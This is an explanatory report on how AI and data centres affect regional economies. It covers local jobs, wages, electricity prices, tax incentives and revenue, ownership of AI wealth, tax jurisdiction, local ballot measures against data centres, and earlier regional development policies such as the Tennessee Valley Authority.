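Operators choose sites in two steps, according to *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026). They first rule out places that lack enough electricity, a fibre connection, land with the right permits or, for some cooling systems, water. They then compare the remaining places on cost and tax terms. Electricity is the strictest requirement, because a large campus draws 100 to 500 megawatts continuously and a county without a high-voltage substation may need years to get one. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure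 Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) adds that a cool climate helps because it cuts the energy needed for cooling.

Smaller places have the best chance of attracting "hyperscale" operators, such as Amazon and Google, which run their own services from their data centres. "Colocation" operators rent space to other companies and prefer big cities. Before their first large data centre opened, the median hyperscale county had about 36,000 private-sector jobs, compared with 366,000 in the median colocation county. Even so, the industry is very unevenly spread. Virginia has 292 of the 1,242 American facilities on the map that Bahar and Wright used.

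### Many builders, few operators

A data centre employs many workers during construction and few afterwards. An article by Bahar and Wright in the trade magazine *Site Selection* gives the example of Meta's data centre in Papillion, Nebraska. It cost more than $2.5 billion and employed more than 1,300 construction workers at the peak, but has created only a little over 300 operating jobs. A typical hyperscale campus employs 50 to 200 people.

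Much of the investment in data centres never reaches local workers, because it pays for servers made elsewhere. Operators in Virginia reported investing $48.6 billion and adding 1,610 jobs in fiscal year 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). About two-thirds of the money went on equipment and software.

Data centre construction can employ people for years, but only while operators keep adding new projects. About half of the 93 host counties in Bahar and Wright's data got more than one large facility, and construction employment was still about 11 percent higher six years after the first one opened.

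Official forecasts often predict many more jobs than the operators report. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that these forecasts use input-output models, which add jobs at suppliers and jobs that depend on workers' spending. Virginia's report adds 22,107 such jobs to the 9,395 at the data centres. These figures are gross, so if an electrician leaves a hospital project to wire a data centre, the model counts the data centre job but does not subtract the one at the hospital.

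### What host counties gained

Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, compared counties that opened their first data centre with similar counties that had none, before and after the opening. Over the first three years, employment rose by about 0.9 percent and wages by 1.1 percent. In the longer term, the gains reached about 3.5 percent for employment and 5 percent for wages.

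Most of the gain went to metropolitan counties, where employment rose by 4.1 percent and wages by 5.5 percent. The effects in less populous counties were negligible, though unemployment fell slightly in non-metropolitan counties. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*, a summary of the research, attributes the difference to the contractors, engineers and suppliers that cities already have. A rural data centre often employs fewer than 100 permanent workers and buys specialised services from outside the county.

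Host and comparison counties may already have been growing at different rates before the data centres arrived. Bahar and Wright found that private employment in future host counties grew by 13.6 percent between 2003 and 2007, against 7.8 percent in other counties. If the comparison counties in Yue and Zeng's study were also growing more slowly, Yue and Zeng's estimates are too high.

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, tried to avoid this problem with a shift-share instrument. It combines a place's exposure to a change, measured beforehand (the share), with the size of the change elsewhere (the shift):

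1. The shares are each county's closeness to a long-distance fibre hub and its share of America's urban college-educated population in 1980.
2. The shifts are the growth of data-centre revenue in China and in the rest of the world outside the United States.
3. Multiplying the two predicts how fast data centres should have grown in each county. If one county's exposure is 3, another's is 1 and foreign revenue grows by 20, the predictions are 60 and 20.
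4. The researchers then ask whether counties with higher predicted growth gained more jobs and income.

Events inside a county, such as the election of a mayor who courts investors, cannot change the prediction for that county. But foreign growth over a given period is the same for every county, so predictions differ between counties only because of fibre and graduates. The method works only if fibre and graduates affected local economies solely through data centres. That is doubtful for graduates, since well-educated counties also gained most from the early internet.

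In a revised version, Alvarez and colleagues replaced the measure of graduates with features of the fibre network, such as terrain that made long routes cheap to build. The new instrument is more convincing because it does not systematically predict how counties fared before data centres expanded. Using it, they still found gains in employment and wages.

In the first version, a rise of about 2.7 times in a county's cumulative data-centre revenue raised employment by 3.9 percent between 1995 and 2020. Total wages and the number of tax returns each rose by 5.9 percent, so the county had more earners but wages per return hardly changed. When the researchers compared only counties in the same state, the employment gain fell to 2.6 percent and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

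### How Bahar and Wright's results changed

The first version of Bahar and Wright's paper covered about 770 facilities and used the synthetic control method to build artificial comparison counties. Total private employment rose by 4 to 5 percent and wages by about 3 percent relative to those counties.

Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* reports revised results covering about 1,500 facilities and 52 projects that companies announced and then cancelled. The researchers now compare places that got a data centre with places that nearly did, which is a better comparison because an operator had judged both suitable. It may still be biased, since a project may fail for reasons that also affect the local economy, such as a weak grid.

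Over the first decade, employment rose by 56 percent in data processing and 43 percent in telecommunications. These industries are small, so the gains come to roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change. The first version implied about 4,400 extra jobs in the median host county, about 500 of them in the information sector, which includes data processing and telecommunications. The revised summary gives no figure for total employment.

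| Study | Who the host counties are compared with | Jobs | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and Zeng | Similar counties with no data centre | +3.5 percent | +5 percent |
| Alvarez and colleagues, first version | Counties with less predicted growth in data centres | +3.9 percent for 2.7 times the revenue | Total +5.9 percent, little change per tax return |
| Bahar and Wright, first version | Artificial comparison counties | +4 to 5 percent | +3 percent |
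| Bahar and Wright, revised | Places where companies cancelled projects | 100 to 200 | No change |

### Why the answers differ

The estimated effect depends heavily on the comparison used. In Bahar and Wright's first version, a simple comparison with other counties gave an employment gain of 15 percent, more than three times the synthetic control estimate. The studies also measure different things. Yue and Zeng estimate the effect of getting a first data centre, while Alvarez and colleagues estimate the effect of having more data-centre business.

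The studies disagree most sharply about rural places. Bahar and Wright's first version found a larger employment gain in rural host counties (5.6 percent) than in urban ones (3.3 percent), the reverse of Yue and Zeng's finding. Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies define "rural". Bahar and Wright called a host county rural if it had fewer jobs than the median host county, which had roughly 100,000 private-sector jobs. Some of their rural counties could therefore count as metropolitan in Yue and Zeng's study.

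Evidence from Texas is less encouraging. Hicks's *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* studies only that state, and Bahar and Wright summarise Hicks's research as showing no measurable effect on total employment.

The new jobs do not seem to have moved from neighbouring counties. In the first version of Bahar and Wright's paper, employment in those counties rose slightly for a few years, and employment across whole commuting zones rose by 1.7 percent. Jobs could still have moved from further away.

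Data centres also attract a narrow range of firms. Bahar and Wright (2026), in *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?*, tracked job advertisements before and after hyperscale sites opened. Advertisements from other data-processing companies within 5 km rose by 184 percent, although this estimate is based on only 17 sites. Software publishers stayed near established pools of talent such as San Francisco and Seattle instead of moving closer, so hosting data centres does not seem to attract software developers.

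### Electricity bills

Whether a data centre raises its neighbours' electricity bills depends on whether the grid has enough spare capacity to supply it. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of 100 a year, sells 10 units of electricity a year and pays 5 to generate each one, so the average cost is 15 per unit. A data centre then buys 5 more units.

- **With spare capacity**, total costs are 100 + 15 × 5 = 175, and the average falls to about 11.7.
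- **Without spare capacity**, the grid might need new equipment costing 60 a year, and generation might cost 7 a unit. Total costs are then 160 + 15 × 7 = 265, and the average rises to about 17.7.

The first case may describe much of the past decade. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that each 10 percent increase in a state's data-centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by about 0.4 percent. Their instrument, the 1947 interstate highway plan, is fairly weak here, and highways may have affected electricity prices in other ways. They warn that supply shortages could reverse the effect.

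Yue and Zeng found the opposite, a price increase of about 5 percent, in places where one utility's area was small enough to study. State averages could hide such local increases. Alvarez and colleagues also found higher prices, but the effect disappeared when they compared counties within the same state.

The shortage may already have begun in some places. Brookings reports that in the PJM grid, which serves 65 million people in 13 states, power supply costs rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and data centres accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase. New power plants take time to build, and Ma's estimates suggest that local generating capacity starts to grow about three years after a county's first data centre, although the timing is uncertain.

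*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models 371 announced projects in Texas. In one representative case, they would raise the cost of electricity by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. About two-thirds of the increase would come from higher wholesale prices. The increase would fall to 0.92 cents if companies built new gas plants near the data centres, and rise to 1.87 cents if data centres did not share the cost of transmission lines.

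### House prices and local taxes

House prices rose by 2 to 5 percent in Bahar and Wright's revised results, and Alvarez and colleagues also found increases. Higher prices help homeowners at the expense of buyers, as happened with subsidised broadband in Britain. Tenants also lose if rents rise but wages do not.

Homeowners may also gain through lower property taxes. SAN's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact* reports that data centres provide nearly half of the property tax revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia, one of the world's largest data-centre clusters. The county has cut its residential property tax rate by 38 percent since 2010, which saves the owner of a median-priced home more than $3,000 a year. In Richland Parish, Louisiana, tax revenue from a Meta project paid for teacher bonuses of up to $50,000. For places like these, the tax revenue may be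 worth more than the jobs, unless the government has already waived it.

### Virginia's tax exemption

Virginia exempts qualifying data centres from sales tax on servers and other equipment. To qualify, operators generally have to invest at least $150 million and create at least 50 jobs, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025). Brookings puts the exemption's cost at $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025. Operators reported a benefit of $1.94 billion, which includes revenue that local governments lost. That is about $1.2 million for each job added that year. When lawmakers renewed the exemption in 2016, they expected it to cost $56.6 million in the 2021 budget year, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia policy group.

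Virginia defends its sales tax exemption by arguing that most of the data centres would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The state's report estimates that investments from fiscal 2024 and 2025 will bring in $5.3 billion of state and local taxes over five years, compared with $3.2 billion of forgone sales tax. The estimate assumes that 90 percent of the investment would not have come without the exemption.

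The result depends heavily on that assumption. Without the exemption, Virginia would have collected both kinds of tax, $8.6 billion in all, on whatever investment still came.

| Share of investment that came only because of the exemption | Tax revenue without it | Tax revenue with it |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | $0.9 billion | $5.3 billion |
| 38 percent | $5.3 billion | $5.3 billion |
| 10 percent | $7.7 billion | $5.3 billion |

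The exemption therefore pays for itself if it attracted more than about 38 percent of the investment. In 2019, Virginia's legislative watchdog estimated that it had attracted 90 percent. Bahar and Wright doubt that tax relief matters that much, at least for hyperscale sites, where it equals only about 2 percent of construction investment. Both views could be partly right, since a small discount will not bring a data centre to a county without power but may determine which of two equally good sites a company chooses.

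Local governments get about two-thirds of the estimated tax revenue from data centres, mostly through property taxes, while sales tax mainly funds the state. Loudoun County can therefore gain from a sales tax exemption that costs the rest of Virginia money. Nationally, much of the effect may be to shift data centres between states, since at least 35 states offer them tax incentives.

In June 2026 Virginia's lawmakers kept the exemption but added a tax of 1.1 cents on each kilowatt-hour that data centres use. They expect it to raise $1.2 billion over two years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026). A data centre drawing a constant 100 megawatts would pay about $9.6 million a year.

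### China's inland computing centres

American counties compete for data centres, while China's central government has planned where many of China's should go. In 2022 it approved eight national computing hubs under a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". Four of them are in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, inland regions that have cheap electricity but are far from the rich coastal cities that need most of the computing. The programme steers work that can wait, such as storage and backup, to the inland hubs and keeps work that needs a quick response near the coast.

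There is much less evidence on local benefits in China than in the United States. Guizhou attracted data centres for Apple, Huawei and Tencent, and its economy was among the fastest-growing in China in the decade to 2020. But the province was also borrowing heavily to build motorways and high-speed railways, so it is unclear how much the data centres contributed. Reuters reported in 2025 that many of China's newer centres were running far below capacity. Construction workers still earned money from those centres, but an underused centre needs few staff and buys little from local suppliers.

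### Mines, power stations and data centres

Like mines and power stations, data centres need a lot of capital and sell most of their output elsewhere. Residents near a data centre pay the same price for AI as everyone else, so the area gains only from what the operator spends or pays in tax there.

Suppose a data centre has revenue of 1,000 a year. It spends 300 on electricity from outside the county, 400 on replacing servers, 20 on local wages and 30 on local taxes, and its owners, who live elsewhere, keep the remaining 250. Official statisticians would add 700 to the county's GDP, because they subtract the electricity but treat the servers as investment. Residents and their local government would receive 50.

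Ore cannot move, so a government can charge a royalty on it without losing it to a neighbour. But a company building a data centre can choose between many suitable sites, and governments compete by offering tax relief. Bahar and Wright consider the American fracking boom the closest comparison. It brought jobs and higher incomes, but also higher housing costs and harm to health.

Power plants, like data centres, employ few people, but they can help the places around them. American farms near new power plants got electricity sooner, whereas a data centre uses power that others could have had.

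Unlike a mine, which closes when its ore runs out, a data centre can keep going. But its operator replaces the servers about every five years and could spend that money elsewhere. The building and grid connection cannot move, which gives the operator a reason to stay.

In *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity*, Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026) argue that quick, secretive deals have left host communities with little lasting benefit. They think growing competition for large sites, grid connections and permits now gives regions more bargaining power. More than 100 American communities have instead paused data centre construction.

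## Ownership and control: who receives the income, who taxes it and who decides

In the data-centre example, residents and their local government received 50 of every 1,000 of revenue, while owners living elsewhere kept 250. If AI did most paid work, whole regions could be in that position. Wages would be a small share of a region's output, and most of the rest would go to the owners of the AI systems, robots, buildings and land.

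Agrawal and colleagues summarise Pascual Restrepo's model of such an economy, in which workers' share of income approaches zero in the long run, even though people still do some jobs. Wages settle near the cost of the computing power that could do the same work.

### A region whose output doubles

Suppose a region produces 100 a year, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. AI doubles output to 200, but the workers' share falls from 60 to 20 percent, so workers now receive 40 and owners 160. If all the workers live in the region,

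residents' income = wages + (residents' share of the capital × income from capital)

| Share of the capital that residents own | Income before | Income after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 |
| One sixth | 67 | 67 |
| One fifth | 68 | 72 |
| Four fifths | 92 | 168 |
| All | 100 | 200 |

Output doubles in every row, but residents' income rises 6 percent if they own a fifth of their region's capital and 83 percent if they own four fifths. Their income falls if they own less than a sixth. Two regions with equal populations, one owning a fifth of its capital and the other four fifths, would have the same GDP per person throughout, but the ratio of their incomes would rise from 1.35 to 2.33.

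The example leaves out taxes. If residents own a fifth of the capital, outside owners receive 32 before and 128 after. A regional government that could tax this income at 25% would collect 8 before and 32 after. If that revenue is counted as residents' income, their total would rise from 76 to 104, instead of from 68 to 72.

It also leaves out prices. If AI made everything residents buy a fifth cheaper, their 72 would buy what 90 did before. But a supplier with few competitors may keep its prices high. Agrawal and colleagues report that Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton find a "double harm" in countries that import AI from such a supplier, because workers lose jobs and their pay buys less. These countries can end up worse off even if AI makes them more productive.

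Residents may also own shares in companies elsewhere. Suppose those shares paid 10 before AI and 40 afterwards, the same fourfold rise as for capital in the region. The income of the region that owns a fifth of its capital would then rise from 78 to 112. A region can therefore gain from AI without owning any of the machines on its territory, provided its people own enough elsewhere.

### Where AI wealth was in late 2026

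Many people own few assets in any region. The poorer half of Americans hold about 1 percent of US stocks, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. In the second quarter of 2025, the richest tenth of households gained $5 trillion in wealth, while the poorer half gained $150 billion. Barr describes a scenario, not a forecast, in which a few AI companies dominate the market and the returns go mainly to their owners. This could happen partly because AI helps to develop better AI, which could give the leading companies a larger advantage than earlier computing companies had.

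These figures do not show where the owners live, but Anthropic's stock market listing gives some idea. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that this valued the San Francisco company at $1.5 trillion. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

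Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares. At $83 a share, that is about $20 billion per founder and $139 billion in total. Employees will also become rich. Bowers (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI are going public*, reports that as the two companies prepared to go public in June, nearly 1,300 people in San Francisco learned that they would soon be multi-millionaires. ABC7 San Francisco's *AI IPO boom set to transform San Francisco* (2026) reported that month that the planned listings were already affecting house prices.

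AI wealth is less concentrated in the Bay Area than these figures suggest. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares, and people around the world own shares in Amazon and Google, often through pension funds. Much of the spending also goes elsewhere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which will go to chip makers, cloud companies and their suppliers. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic shares, which would be worth about $112 billion at the listing price. Other regions might benefit from those gifts, but the founders will choose which ones.

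### Which governments can tax AI income

Taxes on wages would raise little revenue if wages were a small share of income. Governments could tax other things, but these are located in different places.

| Tax on | Government that usually collects it |
|---|---|
| AI developers' pay | Where they work or live |
| Gains from selling shares | Where the owner lives |
| Company profits | Countries where the company has a fixed base, and many US states in proportion to sales there |
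| Data-centre buildings and servers | Where the data centre is |
| Purchases of AI services | Where the customer is |

A poor country without AI developers, shareholders or data centres can tax AI mainly through purchases, and its own people would pay much of that tax. A poor region of a rich country is better placed, because the national government can tax income in rich regions and spend some of it in poor ones. California can likewise spend taxes from San Francisco in its farming counties, but it has no reason to spend them in Ohio.

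Even a government in the right place may collect less than it expects. Stanciuc (2026), in *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs*, lists three things that reduce California's revenue from the AI listings:

- **Early vesting.** Some employees become the full owners of their shares after a period of work, before the company is listed. Suppose a share is worth 20 at that point and 83 at the listing. The state taxes 20 as pay in the earlier year, and the other 63 only when the employee sells.
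- **Early sales.** Companies let employees sell some shares to private investors before the listing. The employees paid tax on those sales at the lower prices of the time.
- **Borrowing.** Rich owners can borrow against their shares instead of selling them, so they have money to spend but no gain to tax. Under American law, their heirs do not owe tax on the gain either.

An owner can also move to a state with no income tax before selling.

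Taxing profits across borders is harder still. A country can usually tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a fixed base there, such as an office, but a company can sell AI subscriptions without one. Some countries therefore tax the revenue of foreign digital companies. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed in outline on another method, which would let the countries where the largest companies have customers tax a quarter of those companies' profits above 10 percent of revenue. The treaty to implement it was still not in force by 2025.

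The amounts differ considerably between methods. Suppose an AI company has revenue of 1,000 and profits of 400, customers in one country pay it 50, and the tax rate on profits is 25 percent.

| Method | Taxable amount | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rules, no office in the country | 0 | 0 |
| 3 percent tax on revenue | 50 | 1.5 |
| The 2021 plan | 5 percent of a quarter of 300 = 3.75 | 0.9 |
| Profits divided by sales, as many US states do | 5 percent of 400 = 20 | 5 |

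Even the method that raises most recovers only a tenth of what the country's customers paid.

Governments may also need tax revenue before AI profits are large enough to supply it. Jackson and Kanik model how a government could compensate workers displaced by AI when one company controls the technology. At first, the company's profits are too small to cover the workers' losses, so the government also has to tax the people who build AI, whose wages are rising. Later, taxing profits is enough. The model has only one economy and one government, but in practice the displaced workers may live in one country while the profits and the AI developers are in another, whose government has little reason to compensate those workers.

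### Owning shares without having a say

Wider share ownership would spread income from AI, but not necessarily control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before going public in the United States, sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Holders | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | Yes | One per share, but at most 49.9 percent in total |
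| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | On a few matters |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | No | 50.1 percent on most matters |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |

The co-founders' Class A shares are a little under a tenth of the company. If the co-founders gave away 80 percent of these shares, they would own about 2 percent of the company and still cast 50.1 percent of the votes. If most of them cannot agree, their special share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The special share disappears once the founders' company has included fewer than three of the co-founders for 90 days.

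Up to 20 percent of the shares sold in Anthropic's initial public offering were for ordinary investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). The offering covered about 5 percent of the company, so these investors received at most about 1 percent of it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to balance profit against the company's stated public purpose, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it. No trustee represents a region. Residents of a poor region who bought Class A shares would receive income from Anthropic but have no real influence over its prices, its customers or where it invests.

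Small shareholders seldom decide anything in ordinary companies either. A region that owned 1 percent of a company with equal voting rights would have 1 percent of the votes. In an ordinary company, though, many small owners, or the pension funds that invest for them, can win a vote by joining together. Special classes of shares have become common. Lichtenberg reports that 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Investors have not obviously suffered, since technology companies with such structures beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

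### Fast trains and the location of managers

A region can also keep its workplaces but lose the decisions about them to head offices elsewhere. French data show this in companies with sites in several places. In 2011 these companies employed about 6 million people, 40 percent of employment in France's for-profit sector, and head offices in Paris managed a large share of those workers.

Charnoz, Lelarge and Trevien (2017), in *Communication Costs and the Internal Organization of Multi-Plant Businesses*, studied how French companies with several sites changed between 1993 and 2011 as the high-speed railway grew. Because a new line also affects the local economy in other ways, such as by raising rents, they compared sites in the same area whose head offices were in different places. If a new line shortens the trip from Lyon to Paris but not from Lyon to Bordeaux, the Lyon sites of Paris companies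 can be compared with those of Bordeaux companies. Both face the same rents and local demand, so a difference between them probably comes from the shorter trip.

At the average service site that benefited, the trains added about one production job and moved about one managerial job to head office. In retail, trade and manufacturing, they added about a fifth of a production job per site. Companies' profit margins rose by around half a percentage point in most industries, but this result is less reliable because the researchers could not make the same comparison for whole companies. The published version of the study (2018) adds that the managers who moved were highly skilled.

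One manager per site is a small change, and the other effects favoured the local site. A government that counted jobs would have seen a gain or no change, even though the best-paid positions and decision-making power moved to the city. The result fits the earlier finding that plant managers had less power in firms with intranets.

AI could take this further by collecting information about a site without a manager's visit. A manager who travels by train still has to go there to learn what is happening, and the researchers infer from their results that in-person meetings remained important despite telephones and email. If AI also did the production work, the site would lose its manager without gaining a production job.

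### Bargaining when nobody needs the region's workers

Workers can bargain because employers need them. Suppose a factory earns 100 a day with its local workers and 20 when they are on strike, so a strike costs the owner 80 a day. If robots could keep the factory earning 95 without the workers, a strike would cost only 5.

Two works published in 2025 apply this idea to whole societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they cannot function without them, and that AI could weaken this dependence little by little. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil. Governments that live on oil revenue have often neglected their people, because they do not depend on taxing them, and income from AI could have the same effect. Applied to regions, the argument goes as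 follows:

1. Governments and companies invest in a place partly because they need its people's work and the taxes on that work.
2. AI that does most paid work removes this need.
3. The owners of AI, and the governments that tax them, can then spend less on the place without losing income.
4. The people who live there have no other way to make them spend.

Oil has not harmed every country that has it. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found oil in its waters in the 1960s, and it later put much of the revenue into a public fund. Countries with weaker institutions have often done worse, which suggests that institutions affect whether a country with oil neglects its people.

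The claim that people would have no other power is also doubtful in a democracy, because votes do not depend on productivity. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom do no paid work. But pensioners are numerous, and almost everyone expects to become one, whereas a region with 5 percent of a country's voters can be outvoted every time. Constitutions sometimes protect such regions, as the American one does by giving each state two senators regardless of population.

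Kulveit and colleagues would reply that elections may depend on governments needing people. A government that no longer relied on citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials might find it easier to ignore them. No country has yet tested this with AI. The argument about votes does not hold between countries, because people in a country that imports AI cannot vote in the country that taxes the AI's owners.

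### The data-centre votes of 3 November 2026

Regions also have land and electricity that AI companies want, and they can refuse to provide them. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Voters chose to limit development in 40 of these, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a count by a lobbying firm. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected additional reviews of industrial projects. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures were in Ohio, where several towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts.

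Most of the measures came from residents' petitions, not local councils. The main complaints were about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, quotes a Texas organiser who says rural voters also linked school closures to tax breaks for data centres. Pro-industry groups spent millions of dollars on the elections with little success. These results are good evidence that people can use votes against rich companies whether or not those companies need their labour.

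Communities gain only limited power by refusing data centres. Ten of the 50 local measures that Montminy counted for the whole year were only advisory. A company that one town refuses can build in another, and the federal government could overrule local bans. According to Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026), the states will probably give the industry little help, but a 1996 law already overrides some local planning rules in telecommunications. In June 2026 a federal agency approved the first AI data centre on public land without a public comment period, according to a conservation group's article, *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* (Groetzinger, 2026).

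When some towns refuse data centres, others can get better terms. Suppose a site in one town is worth 100 to a company and its next-best site, in a second town, is worth 90. The first town can ask for at most 10, because the company would otherwise choose the second. If voters in the second town ban data centres and the next alternative is worth only 40, the first town can ask for up to 60. The second town avoids the costs of a data centre but receives none of this money.

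A ban also does not prevent the other effects of AI. A town that keeps out the servers can still lose accounting jobs to an AI system running in another state. Bargaining over sites can therefore win better terms for hosts, but it gives a region no control over how companies use AI or who owns it.

### Regional decline and political discontent

Voters in declining places also influence national politics. *The Geography of EU Discontent* (Dijkstra, Poelman and Rodríguez-Pose, 2020) compared voting in more than 63,000 electoral districts across the European Union. Support for parties opposed to European integration was mainly associated with local economic and industrial decline, combined with low employment and a less educated workforce.

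Other studies tie such votes to particular economic changes. *Global Competition and Brexit* (Colantone and Stanig, 2018) found more support for leaving the European Union in British regions that had faced stronger competition from Chinese imports. The effect extended beyond people whose own jobs were at risk, which suggests that voters react to what happens to their region as well as to themselves. *Political Machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) found that support for Donald Trump in the 2016 presidential election was higher in American labour markets more exposed to robots. Places also differ in many other ways, such as age and religion, and no study can fully rule out that these differences explain the results.

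These studies are mostly about places that lost factory work. Generative AI mainly affects office work, so discontent could appear next in large cities and in towns with many back offices. Large cities have more voters and more of a country's media and wealth, so governments might respond to them faster than they did to factory towns.

Political pressure does not always help the places that apply it. Los, McCann and colleagues (2017) found in *The Mismatch between Local Voting and the Local Economic Consequences of Brexit* that the British regions that voted most strongly to leave the European Union tended to be the most economically dependent on it.

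## Policies to spread the gains, and how earlier ones performed

Governments can help a lagging place by connecting it, building up its skills and firms, trying to turn it into a new centre, making it easier for people to leave, or sending it money. Each policy addresses a different cause of the gap, and most have a track record from before AI.

### Connection: networks and cheap access to AI

In Britain, broadband subsidies brought jobs to the upgraded areas but little national gain, and in other countries wages rose mainly where people already had the right skills. A chatbot needs little bandwidth, so in rich countries the price of AI may now be a bigger barrier than the internet connection.

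A government could pay for residents' AI subscriptions. At $20 a month, covering 100,000 people in a poor region would cost $24 million a year. Some of them would have paid anyway, and the money would go to AI companies elsewhere. Sharing computers among researchers costs less. Bennet (2026) reports in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) will start with 10 regional computing hubs. These hubs help universities more directly than households or small firms.

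Access to technology does not always improve learning. Peru's government gave laptops to pupils in poor rural schools, and Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, compared schools that did and did not get them. Computers per pupil rose from 0.12 to 1.18, but maths and language scores did not improve. An AI model can explain a sum, which a laptop alone cannot, so access to AI may do more if pupils use it to learn and not just to get answers.

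### Complementary assets: skills and help for small firms

Training seems to work best when it prepares people for particular jobs. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviews randomised trials of American programmes that trained people for industries with well-paid jobs, such as health care and information technology. The programmes raised earnings by more than a tenth in the year after training. But they screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, so a government that enrolled everyone in a declining town should expect smaller gains.

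Trained people may also leave. If a region spends 1 million on training 100 people and 40 of them move to the core, it has paid about 16,700 for each person who stays, not 10,000. AI may also make a skill obsolete. Training that costs 10,000 and raises pay by 2,500 a year takes four years to pay for itself, so it loses money if AI takes over the job after three.

Small firms often need advice more than software. The US Manufacturing Extension Partnership sends advisers to small manufacturers. *Evaluating the Impact of Manufacturing Extension on Productivity Growth* (Jarmin 1999) found that output per worker grew 3.4 to 16 percent more over five years in plants that used the service than in plants that didn't. The range is wide because firms that ask for advice may already be better run, and the estimate depends on how the analysis corrects for this. In July 2026, the government opened a competition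 to run 14 of the partnership's centres (Bennet 2026, *NIST Opens Funding Competition for 14 New Manufacturing Extension Partnership Centers*).

Britain instead offered small firms up to £5,000 off approved software from 2022. It hoped to reach 100,000 firms but closed the scheme early in 2023 because few had applied. A discount is little use to an owner who does not know which software to buy or has no time to install it.

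For poorer countries, the World Bank recommends "small AI", meaning cheap tools that each do one task and run on an ordinary phone. A farmer might photograph a diseased leaf and get a diagnosis. The bank argues that poor places lack computing power, reliable connections, local data and trained staff, and that a small tool needs less of each. Phone messages with farming advice are the closest precedent. Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach (2019) found in *Realizing the potential of digital development* that such messages raised yields by only about 4 percent but cost very little.

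General AI advice has a more mixed record. Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on their phones. On average it made no difference. Owners who had been doing well improved by about 15 percent, while struggling owners did about 8 percent worse, apparently because the struggling owners asked for help with harder problems. This result fits the World Bank's case for single-task tools, which require less judgement from their users, but doesn't directly test it.

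### New centres: the Tennessee Valley Authority

In 1933 the US Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal company, to modernise 163 poor and mostly rural counties. It built dams, roads and a 650-mile canal. The federal government had spent about $20 billion on the TVA by 2000, in 2000 dollars. At its peak in the early 1950s, the subsidy was worth about $750 a year to a typical household, a tenth of its income.

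*Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (Kline and Moretti, 2013) compares Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) counties with 828 counties where Congress nearly created similar authorities. Those counties are an unusually good comparison group because political quarrels stopped the plans. The paper also compares TVA counties with the rest of the South and the rest of the country.

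| | 1940–1960, large subsidies | 1960–2000, small subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| Farm jobs | Grew about 11 to 12 points a decade faster | Lost the earlier gains |
| Manufacturing jobs | Grew about 10 to 12 points a decade faster | Kept growing faster |

Factory wages hardly changed, but family incomes seem to have risen because factories paid better than farms. Manufacturing kept growing without the subsidy, which suggests that factories attracted other factories.

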